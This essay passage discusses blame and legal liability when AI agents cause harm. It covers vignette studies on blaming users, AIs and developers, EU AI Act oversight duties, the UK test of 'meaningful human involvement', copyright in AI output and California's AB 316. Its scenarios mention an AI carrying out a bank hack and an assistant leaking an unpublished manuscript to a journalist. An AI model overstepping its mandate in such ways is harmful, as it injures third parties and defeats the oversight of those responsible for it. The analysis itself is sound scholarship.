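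The reported numbers of participants in the second study don't agree. Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159 people, but the three groups add up to 162, and the statistical tests imply 163. The third study has a similar discrepancy. Errors of this size probably wouldn't erase differences of 20 or 30 points, though someone should check the data. A bigger problem is that the stories differ in more ways than who made the decision. When Brown orders the hacking, he is described as "a malicious user", which may have raised his ratings.

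### Adding a developer

Elish's worry is easier to test when people can also blame a company. In a fourth study, 159 participants rated the AI's developer as well. In one version, Brown asked only for money and then went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch the AI continuously. The developer hadn't carried out adequate security tests.

Participants rated Brown's blame at only 36, compared with 68 for the AI and 82 for the developer, even though he was a likely moral crumple zone as the nearest human who had neglected his supervision. In the other version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer knew from its tests before releasing the AI that it could suggest attacks on banks. Participants then rated Brown's blame at 88 and the developer's at 78.

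These participants didn't shift the blame from the company to the nearest human. But they had read the findings of a completed investigation, so they knew exactly what the developer had neglected. After a real accident, the company usually knows the most about its product, and the public may first hear that somebody wasn't watching. A man who had asked for nothing also received 49 points of blame, which suggests that a person can be blamed a good deal just for being there.

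Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those from the second study. When Brown set only the goal, his rating as a cause was 50.9 without the developer in the story and 38.1 with it, while the AI's rating didn't change significantly. In a fifth study, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating was then 25, although he had done the same thing. If this holds up, a lawyer could make a user seem less of a cause by describing the software in more detail. But the participants came from separate rounds of recruitment, and the stories differed in other ways, such as Brown's political campaign, which appears only in the earlier version.

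All these figures measure what people think about causation, not how much Brown actually caused. The answers are also inconsistent. In the version with the developer where Brown ordered the hacking, participants rated him 86 as a cause but put the likelihood of the losses without him at 59 out of 100. Under Woodward's test, which is whether changing one thing would change the outcome, a person whose absence would probably have made no difference is a weak cause. When participants rated Brown as a cause, they seem to have been rating something closer to how wicked he was.

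Carro and Lagnado found that people still hold humans responsible even when the AI plays the leading part, and they write that this runs counter to the responsibility gap. But Matthias claimed that holding humans responsible would be unfair, not that people wouldn't do it, and a survey of whom people blame can't settle whether it is fair. The results are more useful for predicting what a jury might do, since, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

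### What the law counts as enough involvement

Lawmakers have written several tests of human involvement that apply at different points. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before anything goes wrong. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign competent people to oversee them. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and Baum and colleagues stress that the oversight must be effective.

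The research leader's assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk, although an AI agent that screened job applicants would. The duties don't apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

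Under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. Baum and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether writing an agenda for an AI agent could count as such a modification. If it did, the users who worked hardest to control their AI agents would also face the most legal risk.

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about a person is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person about it, let her contest it and give her access to a human who can intervene. The Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful" means, but ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of cases.

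Suppose the research leader has an AI agent turn down applicants for a paid post. If the agent sends the rejections by itself, the applicants should have these rights. If she approves forty rejections in two minutes, her involvement would be hard to call meaningful, since people often approve things they haven't examined. Writing a careful agenda for the agent might not count as meaningful involvement either. The definition concerns involvement in taking the decision, which seems to mean considering the individual applicant's case, and she would have written the agenda before anyone applied.

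The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users of generally available AI systems enough control over the output to be its authors and own it. One of the report's examples is a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size or pose, or ask for the human hand that holds the newspaper in the picture. People can still own what they add, for instance by rearranging or editing the output. The Office tied its conclusion to the technology of the time, and courts don't have to follow it.

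On this view, the research leader probably didn't have enough control over the wording of the assistant's refusal to the small college to count as its author. She gave the assistant a rule, and it composed the sentences. The organiser can still treat the letter as her answer and hold her to it, because he relied on the refusal and not on its style.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Many of Carro and Lagnado's participants might have found that argument persuasive from a user, since on average they rated the AI as more of a cause than the user whenever the AI chose the means itself. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, because the person suing still has to prove her case. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation,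 foreseeability and other people's fault.

If the student sued the company in California over the leak, the company couldn't argue that the assistant had acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a letter. The outcome could then depend on how specifically the court describes the event. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that exact sentence to that journalist, but the company could easily have foreseen that a program with access to unpublished manuscripts would eventually mention one.
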